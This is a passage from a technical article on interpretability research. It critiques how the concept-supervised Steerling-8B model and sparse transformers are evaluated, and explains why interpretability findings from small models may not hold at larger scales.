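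The shortcut matters either way for comparisons with constrained models, because comparing explanations by length favors the toy network's one-step explanation over the correct two-step one. A dense model read through a cross-layer transcoder could therefore appear to have simpler circuits than a constrained model whose circuits consist of its own neurons and include every step. Deleting the dense model's intermediate neurons, as the researchers did in the toy network, would show whether its shorter circuits leave out steps it needs.

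## Concept-supervised models trained up to 8 billion parameters

Researchers can also specify a model's concepts in advance, instead of restricting its weights or activations and checking afterwards whether interpretable units appear. Guide Labs took this approach with the concept module in Steerling-8B. Madsen and colleagues report that interpretability improved along with capability over three orders of magnitude of training compute, both in autoregressive models, which predict the next token, and in diffusion models such as Steerling-8B, which fill in masked tokens.

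They did the work for Guide Labs, which has a commercial interest in the result because it offers Steerling-8B to users through a product called Clarity. The company ran all the evaluations described below.

### Labelling the training text

Madsen and colleagues found no existing list of concepts broad enough for the text that language models train on, so they built one in three steps:

1. **Tag a sample.** A language model with 24 billion parameters wrote about 500 million tags for 44 million short passages, or chunks, of web text, papers, mathematics and code.
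2. **Group the tags.** A clustering algorithm sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 groups. The researchers dropped incoherent groups and merged near-duplicates. With some extra labels for tone and similar attributes, the final library has 33,732 concepts.
3. **Label everything.** A smaller model learned to predict the concepts and labelled all 11 billion chunks of the training text.

The labels are usable but noisy. A language-model judge rated the labels' relevance to their chunks on a scale of 1 to 5. Concepts traced directly from the tags averaged 3.50, while the smaller model's predictions, which were used to train Steerling-8B, averaged 2.94.

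### How the module splits the internal state

Let $h$ be the transformer's final internal state at a token. A small network turns $h$ into an activation $k_i$ between 0 and 1 for each known concept, meaning one from the library. Another does the same for 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels, giving activations $u_j$. Each concept also has an embedding, a vector that the module adds in proportion to the activation:

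$$\hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i, \qquad \hat{u} = \sum_j u_j U_j, \qquad \varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$$

The model's logit for a token $y$ is then the sum of a known, a discovered and a residual term, where $W_y$ holds the output weights for that token:

$$s_{\text{known}} = W_y \cdot \hat{k}, \qquad s_{\text{disc}} = W_y \cdot \hat{u}, \qquad s_{\text{res}} = W_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

Training minimises the usual prediction loss plus three others:

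$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{LM}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}}$$

The **concept loss** compares predicted concepts with the labels. A label means that a concept appears somewhere in a chunk, but not at which token, so the model first combines its activations into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

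$$p_c = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

Activations of 0.5 and 0.6 at two tokens, for example, give a probability of 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The loss is the cross-entropy between $p_c$ and the label $y_c$ (1 or 0), averaged over the $n$ known concepts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_c \big[y_c \ln p_c + (1-y_c)\ln(1-p_c)\big]$$

The **reconstruction loss** trains the discovered concepts to cover what the labelled ones leave out. It is the average squared difference between $\hat{u}$ and $h - \hat{k}^{\text{GT}}$, where $\hat{k}^{\text{GT}}$ is the known part computed from the labels.

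The **independence loss** discourages the known and discovered parts from carrying the same information:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{indep}} = \frac{\lVert \Psi^\top \Phi \rVert_F^2}{d^2(M-1)}$$

Here $\Phi$ and $\Psi$ hold the known and discovered parts at $M$ masked tokens, with their averages subtracted, and $d$ is the model's width. The numerator is the sum of the squared entries of $\Psi^\top\Phi$, which is zero when the two parts have no linear relationship.

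Early in training, the module's predictions are poor, so the model receives the labelled concepts instead, which is called teacher forcing. Steerling-8B's use of teacher forcing fell from 100% to 50% of the time over 1.2 trillion tokens of pretraining, then to zero over 150 billion tokens of mid-training, a second training stage.

Madsen and colleagues chose diffusion partly because it trains the model on masked tokens. This lets them estimate how much an input token mattered by comparing it with a mask, which the model already knows how to handle. Steerling-8B can also retrieve training passages similar to its output, but Madsen and colleagues caution that similarity doesn't show that a passage influenced the output.

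### An exact sum that leaves the output unchanged

Madsen and colleagues emphasise that the three-part sum is exact. But the residual is defined as whatever makes it exact:

$$\hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + (h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}) = h$$

If one entry of $h$ is 10 and the concepts contribute 3 and 5, the residual is 2. If the concepts contribute 1 and 2, the residual is 7, and the total is still 10. By these definitions, the trained model passes on the same internal state it would have passed on without the module. Any dense model's internal state can be split this way with any set of concept vectors, even meaningless ones, so the exact sum is not evidence that the concepts matter.

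Training has to limit the model's reliance on the residual. Madsen and colleagues randomly dropped parts of the residual, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% in mid-training, which penalises a model that relies on it. They also tried removing the residual altogether, which forces everything through the concepts, but this reduced capability enough that they kept the residual.

Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo (2025) described the company's earlier design in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters*. Its module passed on only $\hat{k} + \hat{u}$, and they reported that it scaled "without sacrificing performance". The later ablation suggests that this restriction did reduce performance.

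### The cost in capability

The best evidence on cost comes from pairs of small models trained on the same data. Madsen and colleagues trained autoregressive and diffusion models with and without the concept module, using the same web text, optimizer and schedule. For each type, they fitted the lowest loss at each compute budget $C$ to a power law:

$$\mathcal{L}^*(C) \propto C^{\alpha}$$

A more negative exponent means that loss falls faster as compute grows.

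| | Without concepts | With concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.070 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.072 |

Madsen and colleagues describe this as a small, fixed shift in the exponents and conclude that the penalty doesn't grow with scale. The exponents favour the concept models, but they can't be taken literally, because models with steeper curves would eventually overtake the ordinary ones. Madsen and colleagues suspect that the library, which is the same size in every model, overburdens the smallest models and makes the curve look too steep. The fits therefore show no sign of a growing penalty in the tested range, but they don't establish how large the penalty is at 8 billion parameters.

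Ismail and colleagues also compared models trained on the same data, at three sizes for each type. Average accuracy on five benchmarks was nearly the same with and without the module, especially for the larger models. This is encouraging, particularly because the module had no residual.

The table compares Steerling-8B itself with other organisations' models, which used different data and 2 to 16 times as much compute. The scores are benchmark averages, in percent.

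| Model | Base model, seven benchmarks | Instruction-tuned, six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not given |
| LLaDA 8B (diffusion) | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

The base model scores about 10% below the other models' average, which Madsen and colleagues reasonably call competitive for its compute. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, the gap is about 26%. The comparison leaves out programming, where the base model solved only 8.5% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard test.

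It is unclear how much of the gap the concept module caused. Madsen and colleagues trace some of the model's weaknesses to a shortage of mathematics and code in the pretraining data and to a schedule that masked too many tokens late in pretraining. Comparing the model with a dense 8-billion-parameter model trained on the same data and schedule would separate these causes from the module's effect.

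### Four measures of interpretability

| Measure | What it captures | Relation to training |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | Match between predicted concepts and labels on new text | Same formula as a training loss |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | Linear overlap between known and discovered concepts | Same formula as a training loss |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | Share of the logit that comes from concepts | Reconstruction loss and residual dropout push it up |
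| Known concept alignment (higher is better) | Match between a concept's name and the tokens it promotes | No loss of its own in pretraining |

To measure alignment, the researchers find the tokens whose logits a concept's embedding $K_c$ raises most. A language model then rates how well these tokens fit the concept's name and description on a scale from 1 to 5.

Concept contribution compares the sizes of the three terms that make up a logit:

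$$\frac{|s_{\text{known}}| + |s_{\text{disc}}|}{|s_{\text{known}}| + |s_{\text{disc}}| + |s_{\text{res}}|}$$

Steerling-8B scored 0.876 after mid-training. It would be easy to read this as saying that named concepts explain 88% of each prediction, but the measure counts known and discovered concepts together and ignores whether they cancel out. These invented cases show how much it can hide:

| Known | Discovered | Residual | Logit | Contribution |
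|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 1 | 8 | 0.88 |
| 5 | −5 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |

In the second row, the named concepts contribute only about 6% of the logit. In the third row, the contributions of the two kinds of concept cancel, so the net logit equals the residual's contribution, but the score is the highest of the three. Reporting the named concepts' share separately would make the measure much more informative.

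The concept loss is also hard to interpret. Steerling-8B's value is 0.002, which looks tiny, but almost every one of the 33,732 concepts is absent from any given chunk. In the held-out test of the annotator, chunks had about 8 predicted concepts each. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of $p = 8/33{,}732$ would get

$$-\big[p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)\big] \approx 0.0022$$

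A loss of 0.002 therefore can't show that Steerling-8B detects concepts. The model may well detect them, but a useful score would have to compare its predictions with a guess of this kind.

Ismail and colleagues used a better measure of detection, the AUC, which is the probability that a chunk with a concept gets a higher score for it than a chunk without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 however rare the concept is. They found that detection "stays flat across model sizes", whereas Madsen and colleagues found that the concept loss improved. The two results are compatible because the loss also depends on how well calibrated the probabilities are, and the model designs differed. Whether concept detection improves with scale may depend on the measure used.

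A simpler problem with the independence loss is that it measures covariance, which depends on how large the activations are. If the activations in both parts shrink by half, the loss falls to a sixteenth of its value, even though the two parts are as closely related as before. Measuring correlation instead would avoid this.

### What the size series covers

Training the concept models in the size series took between $10^{19}$ and about $3 \times 10^{20}$ floating-point operations, a 31-fold range. Training Steerling-8B took about 250 times the upper figure. The claim of three orders of magnitude therefore depends on including Steerling-8B. For autoregressive models, the evidence covers only about one and a half orders of magnitude.

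The gap between the series and Steerling-8B is mostly in training data. The series includes transformers of up to 5.7 billion parameters, not much smaller than Steerling-8B, but its largest compute budget would be enough to train a model of that size on only about 8 billion tokens, compared with 1.35 trillion for Steerling-8B.

Madsen and colleagues fitted each measure $m$ in two ways, first to compute alone and then to the numbers of parameters $P$ and training tokens $D$:

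$$m(C) = e \pm A C^{-\beta}, \qquad m(P,D) = e \pm \big(A_P P^{-\alpha} + A_D D^{-\beta}\big)$$

Here $e$ is the value that the measure approaches as scale grows without limit. All four measures improved with compute in both types of model. Compute alone explained 49–75% of the variation between the small models, and the joint formula explained 62–94%. The joint fits suggest that more parameters mainly improve the concept and independence losses, while more data mainly improves alignment.

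Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that larger models have more room to keep concepts apart. This is plausible, but the smallest models in the series had to fit all 33,732 concepts into 320 dimensions. Some of the improvement may come from relieving this unusual crowding, and that part would level off once models are wide enough.

The researchers then used fits from the small diffusion models to predict Steerling-8B's scores:

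| Measure | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

Guide Labs describes the independence loss as better than predicted, which is true of the prediction from compute alone. But the actual loss was two and a half times the 0.62 predicted by the joint formula, which explains the small models better. Alignment was slightly worse than both predictions.

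The measures didn't improve steadily during Steerling-8B's pretraining either. Concept contribution rose from 0.62 to 0.85, but the independence loss rose sharply in the final third. Alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and ended at 3.73, although it had seemed to improve with data in the small models. Madsen and colleagues blame the rise in the independence loss on heavy masking and the reduction in teacher forcing. Mid-training brought the loss down from 1.91 to 1.55, but after instruction tuning it was 2.86, while contribution and alignment improved slightly. Changes in the training recipe can therefore outweigh any effect of scale on the independence loss.

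These results support claim (a), that a constrained model's score stays high as the model grows, but only for measures specific to the module. They don't show whether a person would find the rest of the transformer easier to understand.

### Better scores without better understanding

Larger models usually fit their training labels better, whatever the labels mean. The concept and independence losses are also training objectives, so their improvement with compute is close to what one would expect from any loss. The labels come from a model with about 0.6 billion parameters, so a larger model could lower its concept loss by learning that model's mistakes.

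Critics of training on interpretability signals object more broadly that training rewards whatever improves the signal, even if the model only appears more interpretable. This can happen without deception. For example, Steerling-8B could raise its concept contribution by moving information from the residual into discovered concepts that nobody understands, which would not help a person understand the prediction.

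Alignment scores are the best evidence against this objection, because no pretraining loss directly rewards a match between a concept's name and the tokens it promotes. But with teacher forcing, the embeddings of a chunk's labelled concepts help predict the chunk's words, so training should indirectly push each embedding towards words typical of its concept. A high alignment score is still good evidence that the embeddings have sensible meanings, but it doesn't measure how much the model relies on them.

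A stronger test would use a measure that wasn't used in training. Ismail and colleagues tried one such measure, the share of a concept's probability that falls on its ten most likely tokens, and found that this share didn't fall in larger models. However, a concept's probability can be concentrated on a few tokens that don't fit its name.

### Leakage through concept values

A concept's activation can carry information that isn't in its name. Mahinpei and colleagues described this problem, known as concept leakage, in 2021. Suppose "sports" has an activation of 0.7 in texts about men's sports and 0.9 in texts about women's sports. A person reading the explanation sees "sports" both times, but the model can use the difference to choose between "he" and "she".

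The prediction loss encourages leakage, because any extra information in the activations can help predict the next word. Teacher forcing counteracts this by replacing the activations with labels, which are either 0 or 1. But Steerling-8B finished training entirely on its own activations. It uses at most 32 known concepts per token, which limits how much can leak, though 32 continuous values can still carry a lot of information.

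In tests at about 1 billion parameters, using teacher forcing less than half the time lowered alignment without improving capability. This would be expected if leakage were changing what the concepts mean, though it isn't direct evidence. When mid-training reduced teacher forcing to zero in Steerling-8B, alignment rose slightly, from 3.73 to 3.77. But mid-training also included a loss that directly rewards concept-related words, so the rise doesn't rule out leakage.

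The independence loss can't detect the problem because it compares known concepts with discovered ones, not with the known concepts' own labels. A direct test would take many texts labelled "sports" and check whether the exact activation of the sports concept predicts something else about them, such as gender.

### Whether the model uses its concepts

A model can predict that a concept is present without using that prediction to choose its words. Madsen and colleagues' main evidence on whether the models use their concept predictions comes from steering. They added a concept's embedding to the transformer's internal state at a chosen layer and every later one, then checked whether the output moved towards the concept. For 72 random concepts, a language model scored both the presence of the concept and the quality of the text from 0 to 2.

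| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Pretrained, concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Pretrained, steered | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Mid-trained, steered | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering the pretrained model made the concept more prominent than prompting did, but lowered the quality of the text. For about a third of concepts, the activation stayed near zero at every steering strength. Madsen and colleagues associate this failure with less frequent concepts. In those cases, adding the vector that the model uses to express a concept did not make the model detect that concept, even though an explanation shows the vector and the detection under the same name.

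Madsen and colleagues responded by training the model on steering. In four short phases of mid-training, they injected concept embeddings and rewarded the model for activating the matching concept and producing words typical of it. In a trial run, these phases raised the concept score from 1.21 to 1.24 and the quality score from 0.99 to 1.14, with little effect on other benchmarks. Steering training is therefore useful for control, but it is weaker evidence about how the model works on ordinary text, because it teaches the model to respond to an intervention that never happens when the model processes such text.

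The module's position also limits what steering can show. The module comes after the last transformer layer, so the earlier layers don't use the concept activations. Steering changes the computation in those earlier layers without going through the activations. The embeddings can therefore be good steering directions even if the activations don't explain well why the model produced a word.

A more relevant test would set one active concept to zero on ordinary text while keeping the input, the other concepts and the residual fixed. If the concept affects predictions in the way its name suggests, predictions of related words should worsen much more than other predictions, and more than they would if another active concept of similar strength were removed. Guide Labs has released both the base and the instruction-tuned model, so other groups could run this test without training their own.

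## Why small models can mislead about larger ones

Guide Labs could check the trends in its small models because it later trained Steerling-8B. One of its four measures came out much worse than the better-fitting formula had predicted. Most constrained models have no large version to check against, so the best available evidence comes from earlier attempts to extend findings about dense models to new sizes and data, and from looking for ways a small experiment could go wrong.

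### Earlier tests on dense models

In 2023, circuit studies mostly covered models with around 100 million parameters or fewer. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023), Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues applied the same methods to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, to find out how it picks the letter of the right answer in multiple-choice questions.

Forty-five of the model's more than 5,000 attention heads and MLP layers accounted for 80% of the direct positive effect on the right letter's logit. Copying the activations of these 45 from one prompt into another carried over most of the model's performance. Some of them, the "correct letter" heads, attend from the end of the prompt to the letter of the right option and copy it. Lieberum and colleagues compressed the queries and keys of these heads to three dimensions without loss of performance, and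 guessed that those dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "third item".

That explanation is incomplete, because it implies that the compressed heads should work with any labels. With random capital letters instead of A to D, they recovered only a third to a half of the loss, so part of what they use must be specific to the usual letters. Finding the parts was therefore easier at this size than explaining what they compute.

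Even in very small models, a simplification that matches the model on familiar inputs can fail on new ones. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to match brackets of 20 types, then simplified an attention head by keeping only the main dimensions of its queries and keys. With four dimensions, the simplified model agreed with the original almost every time on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns it often disagreed with the original, which still did almost perfectly.

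A different simplification, which made the head put all its attention on a single token, erred in the opposite direction. The simplified model did slightly better than the original on brackets nested more deeply than in training, so a person relying on it would have overestimated the original. These experiments varied the data, not the model's size, but they are relevant here because people use larger models on a wider range of inputs.

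The best evidence that findings do transfer comes from the Pythia series of dense models. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-step algorithm that the 160-million-parameter model uses to complete sentences about John and Mary with the right name. The researchers then measured how much each step matters in larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters. The scores were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step.

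During training, individual attention heads stopped performing their functions and others took over, while the algorithm stayed the same. A description of the algorithm should therefore transfer to larger models better than a list of heads. Tigges and colleagues caution that they chose tasks small models can do, and that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

Two later papers give mixed evidence on whether circuits transfer. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) uses the important nodes in a small model to predict those in a larger one. Across two model families and six tasks, the predicted circuits were often faithful, and sometimes more faithful than circuits estimated directly on the larger model. But *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports a failed transfer within a single model,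 Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On one variant of a task, the circuit found for that variant was 93% faithful, while the circuit found for another variant was only 39% faithful. If rewording a task can reduce faithfulness this much, agreement between two model sizes on one wording is only modest evidence that findings from the smaller model apply to the larger one.

### Simple data

The Sparse Transformer was trained on children's stories, where the word "star" nearly always means a light in the sky. A neuron that responds to "star" would look monosemantic on these stories. In a model trained on ordinary text, a similar neuron might also respond to film actors and hotel ratings, and no test on stories could reveal this. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, saying that the model's neurons specialise in surface patterns, characters' states and simple narrative conventions, and that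 abstract reasoning and world knowledge are beyond a model of this size.

Training each size on both kinds of text would separate the effect of the data from the effect of size. These explanation scores are invented:

| | Children's stories | Web text |
|---|---|---|
| Small constrained model | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Large constrained model | 0.86 | 0.60 |

A team that used only stories would report that size makes no difference. One that compared the small story model with the large web model would report a drop of 0.25, but 0.15 of that comes from the change of text. Comparing all four models shows that greater size reduces interpretability, but only on the richer data.

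### Behaviours chosen because they are easy to read

Researchers usually study behaviours that the model performs well, which makes sense for early work because a circuit for a failed task would explain little. Lieberum and colleagues used six exam topics on which Chinchilla does particularly well. Korznikov and colleagues extracted circuits for 15 additional prompts, and the model gave the predicted word a probability above 80% on every one. Such prompts probably contain strong, simple cues.

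The bias gets worse when researchers follow the same behaviours across sizes. Suppose a small model has 100 behaviours, 80 of which have readable circuits. A larger model keeps all 100, with the same 80 circuits still readable, and gains 300 new behaviours, 90 of which have readable circuits. Researchers who track only the original 100 will find no change, even though the share of the model's behaviours with readable circuits has fallen from 80% to about 43%.

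Larger models can have behaviours that smaller ones lack. When Chinchilla models had to give the letter of the right answer to multiple-choice questions, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about the same as guessing, and the 70-billion version scored 68%. A series that ended at 7 billion parameters would have had no circuit for this skill to study. Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the skill appears late because multiple-choice questions are rare in the training text, not because the task is inherently hard.

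Random sampling would reduce the bias. Researchers could draw tokens at random from ordinary text, keep those that the model predicts well, and extract a circuit for each. For the larger model, they should report one average for tokens that both models predict well and another for tokens that only the larger model predicts well.

### A loss law that misses the dead neurons

Korznikov and colleagues fitted a formula to the losses of all 35 of their models:

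$$\mathcal{L}(M,K) = 1.696 \times M^{-0.038} \times K^{-0.015}$$

Here $M$ is the number of neurons in an MLP layer divided by the 256 residual channels, and $K$ is the number of neurons that may be active at once. For the main Sparse Transformer, with $M = 32$ and $K = 8$, this gives

$$1.696 \times 0.877 \times 0.969 \approx 1.44$$

The measured loss was 1.466, so an error of 0.025 is less than 2% of the loss. But that error is two thirds as large as the effect of doubling the width, which the formula predicts would lower the loss by only about 0.037.

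Under the formula, cutting $K$ from 64 to 8 requires only about 2.3 times the width to keep the loss the same. Korznikov and colleagues suggest on this basis that very sparse transformers may not have to sacrifice performance. Extrapolating the formula to $M = 1{,}024$, which is 32 times the width of the main model, would give a loss of 1.26, with a range of 1.24 to 1.30 from the 95% interval for the width exponent alone (−0.041 to −0.034).

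The 35 models cover too narrow a range. They all have five layers and share one random seed, so the fit can't show what happens with more layers or a different seed. The formula also has no minimum above zero, so its predicted loss approaches zero as the width grows, which is impossible for text that can't be predicted perfectly. Even a perfect prediction of the loss wouldn't show whether anyone could interpret the model.

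Some neurons in the same 35 models are "dead" by the end of training, which here means they are active on fewer than one token in a million. The formula does not capture this warning sign.

| Width multiplier, with 8 active neurons | Neurons per layer | Dead | Live neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8,192 | 3.5% | about 7,900 |
| 64 | 16,384 | 22.9% | about 12,600 |

Doubling the width increased the number of live neurons by only about 60%, even though the training program reset nearly inactive neurons every 1,000 steps. A neuron affects the output at a token only if it is among the eight strongest there, and it receives a training signal only when it affects the output, so one that falls behind may never recover. Allowing 16 active neurons at the larger width reduced the share of dead neurons to 15.7%.

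Korznikov and colleagues chose the narrower model for their experiments partly for this reason. If they had stopped at that width, they would have seen little sign of dead units. An explanation score would not reveal them either, because studies usually leave dead units out of the sample. A study should therefore report the share of dead units alongside the score at every size, and test at least one model larger than the largest it plans to analyze.

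Dead neurons may be a failure of the training recipe, in which case a better reset rule could fix them. One jump is therefore not enough evidence to conclude that wide TopK models can't work. Training failures also don't always become more common with scale. *Asymmetric Scaling Laws from Sparse Features* (Sous and Winer, 2026) analyses a simple model in which a rare but very strong feature can make training diverge, but this becomes less likely as the dataset grows.

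### Ways around the constraint

A constraint restricts one property of a network, and training lowers the loss using whatever remains unrestricted. The clearest known example is the way softmax linear units hide some features, which is one reason Korznikov and colleagues use a hard limit instead.

The Sparse Transformer's TopK rule sets a hard limit on how many neurons are active, but not on how strongly they activate, which combinations they form or what the attention layers do. There are about $5 \times 10^{26}$ ways to choose 8 neurons out of 8,192, and doubling the number of neurons multiplies that by more than 250. If the model represents meanings as combinations of neurons, each neuron may be part of many unrelated combinations.

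Small models may gain little from using combinations of neurons, because they can lower their loss a lot by learning common words and phrases, each of which fits in one neuron. A larger model has already learned those, and the patterns it has left to learn are rarer and probably depend more often on several conditions at once. The pressure to use combinations could therefore grow with size, although nobody has established that it does in TopK models.

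Labelled text would help to detect whether a concept becomes spread across neurons as a model grows. For a concept such as sarcasm, researchers could compare how well the best single neuron detects it with how well the best group of eight does. Suppose the AUC (0.5 for guessing, 1 for perfect detection) is 0.90 for the single neuron and 0.92 for the group in a small model, but 0.75 and 0.95 in a large one. The large model represents sarcasm better, but no single neuron captures it as well as one did in the small model. Researchers would need to choose the neurons using one set of text and score them on another, because a wider model has many more possible groups and so a greater chance that one scores well by luck.

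Researchers could adapt the on-off test from the weight-sparse study to check whether larger models depend more on how strongly neurons activate. They would replace each active neuron's value with its average when active, and see whether the loss rises more in larger models.

### Explainers weaker than the model

GPT-4o-mini described the neurons of the five-layer Sparse Transformer, which was trained only on children's stories. GPT-4o-mini has much broader knowledge, so it can recognise everything the smaller model could have learned. This advantage shrinks as constrained models get more capable, and the most capable model at any time would have no stronger model to explain it.

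A weak explainer produces a low score, just as an unreadable unit does. If a neuron responds to a particular kind of error in a mathematical proof, an explainer that can't follow the proof might write "mathematical text". The judge would then wrongly predict that the neuron responds to every mathematical passage, and the score would be low. Both models might also be too weak to notice a pattern that a human expert would see at once.

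Using two explainers of different strength on the same units at every size would help to tell these apart. The scores below are invented:

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker explainer | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Stronger explainer | 0.82 | 0.80 |

With the weaker explainer alone, the large model seems much harder to read. The stronger explainer removes most of the drop in score, so the weaker one must have been the main limit. If the scores from both explainers had fallen equally, the units would be a more likely cause, though an even better explainer might still succeed. The choice of explainer already had a large effect on the pass rates for single weights.

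Researchers could also test explainers on a rule they already know. They could add documents to the training text in which, for example, a codeword appears only after two contradictory statements, and check whether the explainer identifies this rule in a unit that detects it. Repeating this with harder rules would show where each explainer starts to fail.

### Circuits that grow with the behaviour

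Even if two models use the same algorithm, the larger one may spread it over more parts. Tigges and colleagues searched each Pythia model for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80% of the model's performance. Larger models tended to have larger circuits on all four tasks, with correlations between 0.6 and 0.9.

The suite has only six sizes between 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters. With six points, a correlation below about 0.8 could easily be chance, so the evidence is strong by itself for only one task. The circuits also consisted of whole attention heads and MLP layers, and larger models have more of both. The weight-sparse size comparison found the opposite trend, with circuits that shrank as the models became wider. The two comparisons used different kinds of model and counted circuit size differently, which could explain the disagreement, so neither result can safely be applied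 to the other kind of model.

The behaviour itself can also grow to include more variants of a task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* measures the overlap between circuits for different variants of the same task, as the share of important connections in either circuit that are in both. The average overlap ranged from 0.30 to 0.66, depending on the task, the model and what varied. In the failed transfer in Qwen, it was 0.46. At that overlap, two circuits of 100 connections share 63, so a person who wants to understand both variants has to explain 137 connections. Further variants would add more.

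Large models handle more variants of most tasks than small ones. The circuit for one fixed wording could therefore shrink as models grow, even while the full explanation of the behaviour gets longer. To detect this, researchers could extract circuits for one variant, then two, then four and so on, and count the connections in the combined circuit each time. If the count levels off quickly in a small model but keeps rising in a large one, the result for a single wording is misleading.

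### Features too rare for the sample

Many of the things a language model could learn appear in very little of its training text. Sous and Winer work out how many features a dataset contains at all when the features get steadily rarer. If feature number $j$ appears in a share $1/j^{a}$ of the examples, with $a$ greater than 1, the number that appear at least once in $D$ examples is roughly

$$\Gamma\!\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{a}\right) D^{1/a}$$

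where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, a standard extension of the factorial. For $a = 2$, the formula becomes $1.77\sqrt{D}$:

| Training examples | Features that appear at least once |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 180 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1,800 |
| 100,000,000 | about 18,000 |

A dataset a hundred times larger contains only ten times as many features. A network with 1,000 units has plenty of room for the features in the smaller dataset but too little for those in the larger one, so its units could be monosemantic after training on the smaller dataset and polysemantic after training on the larger one, with no change in architecture.

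The theory covers a linear model on fixed random features. Sous and Winer found the same kind of data shortage in a two-layer ReLU network. They haven't tested transformers, so the table illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate anything about real language models.

Rare features can also be missing from the text used for evaluation. A unit that is active on one token in a million has a 37% chance of never activating in a million tokens. A 95% chance of collecting at least ten active examples requires about 16 million tokens.

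This may even affect the count of dead neurons. The activation counts that Korznikov and colleagues publish for single neurons imply that they used about 2.5 million tokens of text. If they used the same text to identify dead neurons, a neuron counts as dead if it activated on fewer than three tokens. Some of the 22.9% could then be very specialised neurons. Running the wide model on ten times as much text would show whether they are.

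Researchers can plot the number of units that have activated at least once against the amount of text searched. If the curve is still rising at the end, the sample is too small. If it is flat for the small model but still rising for the large one, the comparison leaves out more of the large model's units, probably the more specialised ones.

### Fitting a trend in the gap

The checks above look for particular causes. A team could also measure directly whether the constrained model keeps its lead over a loss-matched dense model, which is claim (b), by training both at several sizes and fitting a line to the gap. In this invented example, size means the constrained model's total parameters, and $x$ goes up by one for each tenfold increase:

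| Parameters | x | Constrained model | Dense model with the same loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 100 million | 1 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.22 |
| 1 billion | 2 | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| 10 billion | 3 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.17 |

The slope of the best-fitting line is

$$b = \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(g_i - \bar{g})}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2} = \frac{-0.13}{5} = -0.026$$

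where $g_i$ is the gap at size $i$ and the bars mark averages. The lead shrinks by about 0.026 with every tenfold increase, even though the constrained scores are almost flat.

The intervals in the Sparse Transformer study, with 100 neurons per model, imply a standard error of about 0.034 for each gap. The standard error of the slope is then $0.034/\sqrt{5} \approx 0.015$, and its 95% interval runs from −0.056 to +0.004. The lead is probably shrinking, but a constant lead is still compatible with the data. Detecting a slope of this size with 80% power would take about 270 neurons per model.

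Extrapolation is much less certain. At a trillion parameters, the line predicts a gap of 0.13, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.24, so the lead could almost disappear or be as large as it was at 100 million parameters. The interval also assumes that the trend stays straight, which it can't do forever because the scores can't exceed 1.

So far the calculation includes only the luck of which neurons the team sampled. Another training run with a different random seed would also give a somewhat different gap. The scatter of the points around the line reflects both kinds of luck, but estimating scatter from a few points is unreliable, and the interval has to be wider to allow for that. The multiplier comes from the t-distribution:

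| Model sizes in the series | Standard errors on each side of the slope, for a 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | can't be calculated |
| 3 | 12.7 |
| 4 | 4.3 |
| 6 | 2.8 |
| 8 | 2.4 |

With four sizes, the interval for the slope becomes −0.065 to +0.013.

A line fits any two points exactly, so results from only two model sizes can't show how much the data scatter around the trend or whether the trend bends. In the example, the slope is −0.04 between the first two sizes, +0.01 between the middle two and −0.06 between the last two. A team that had only the middle two would conclude that the lead is growing.

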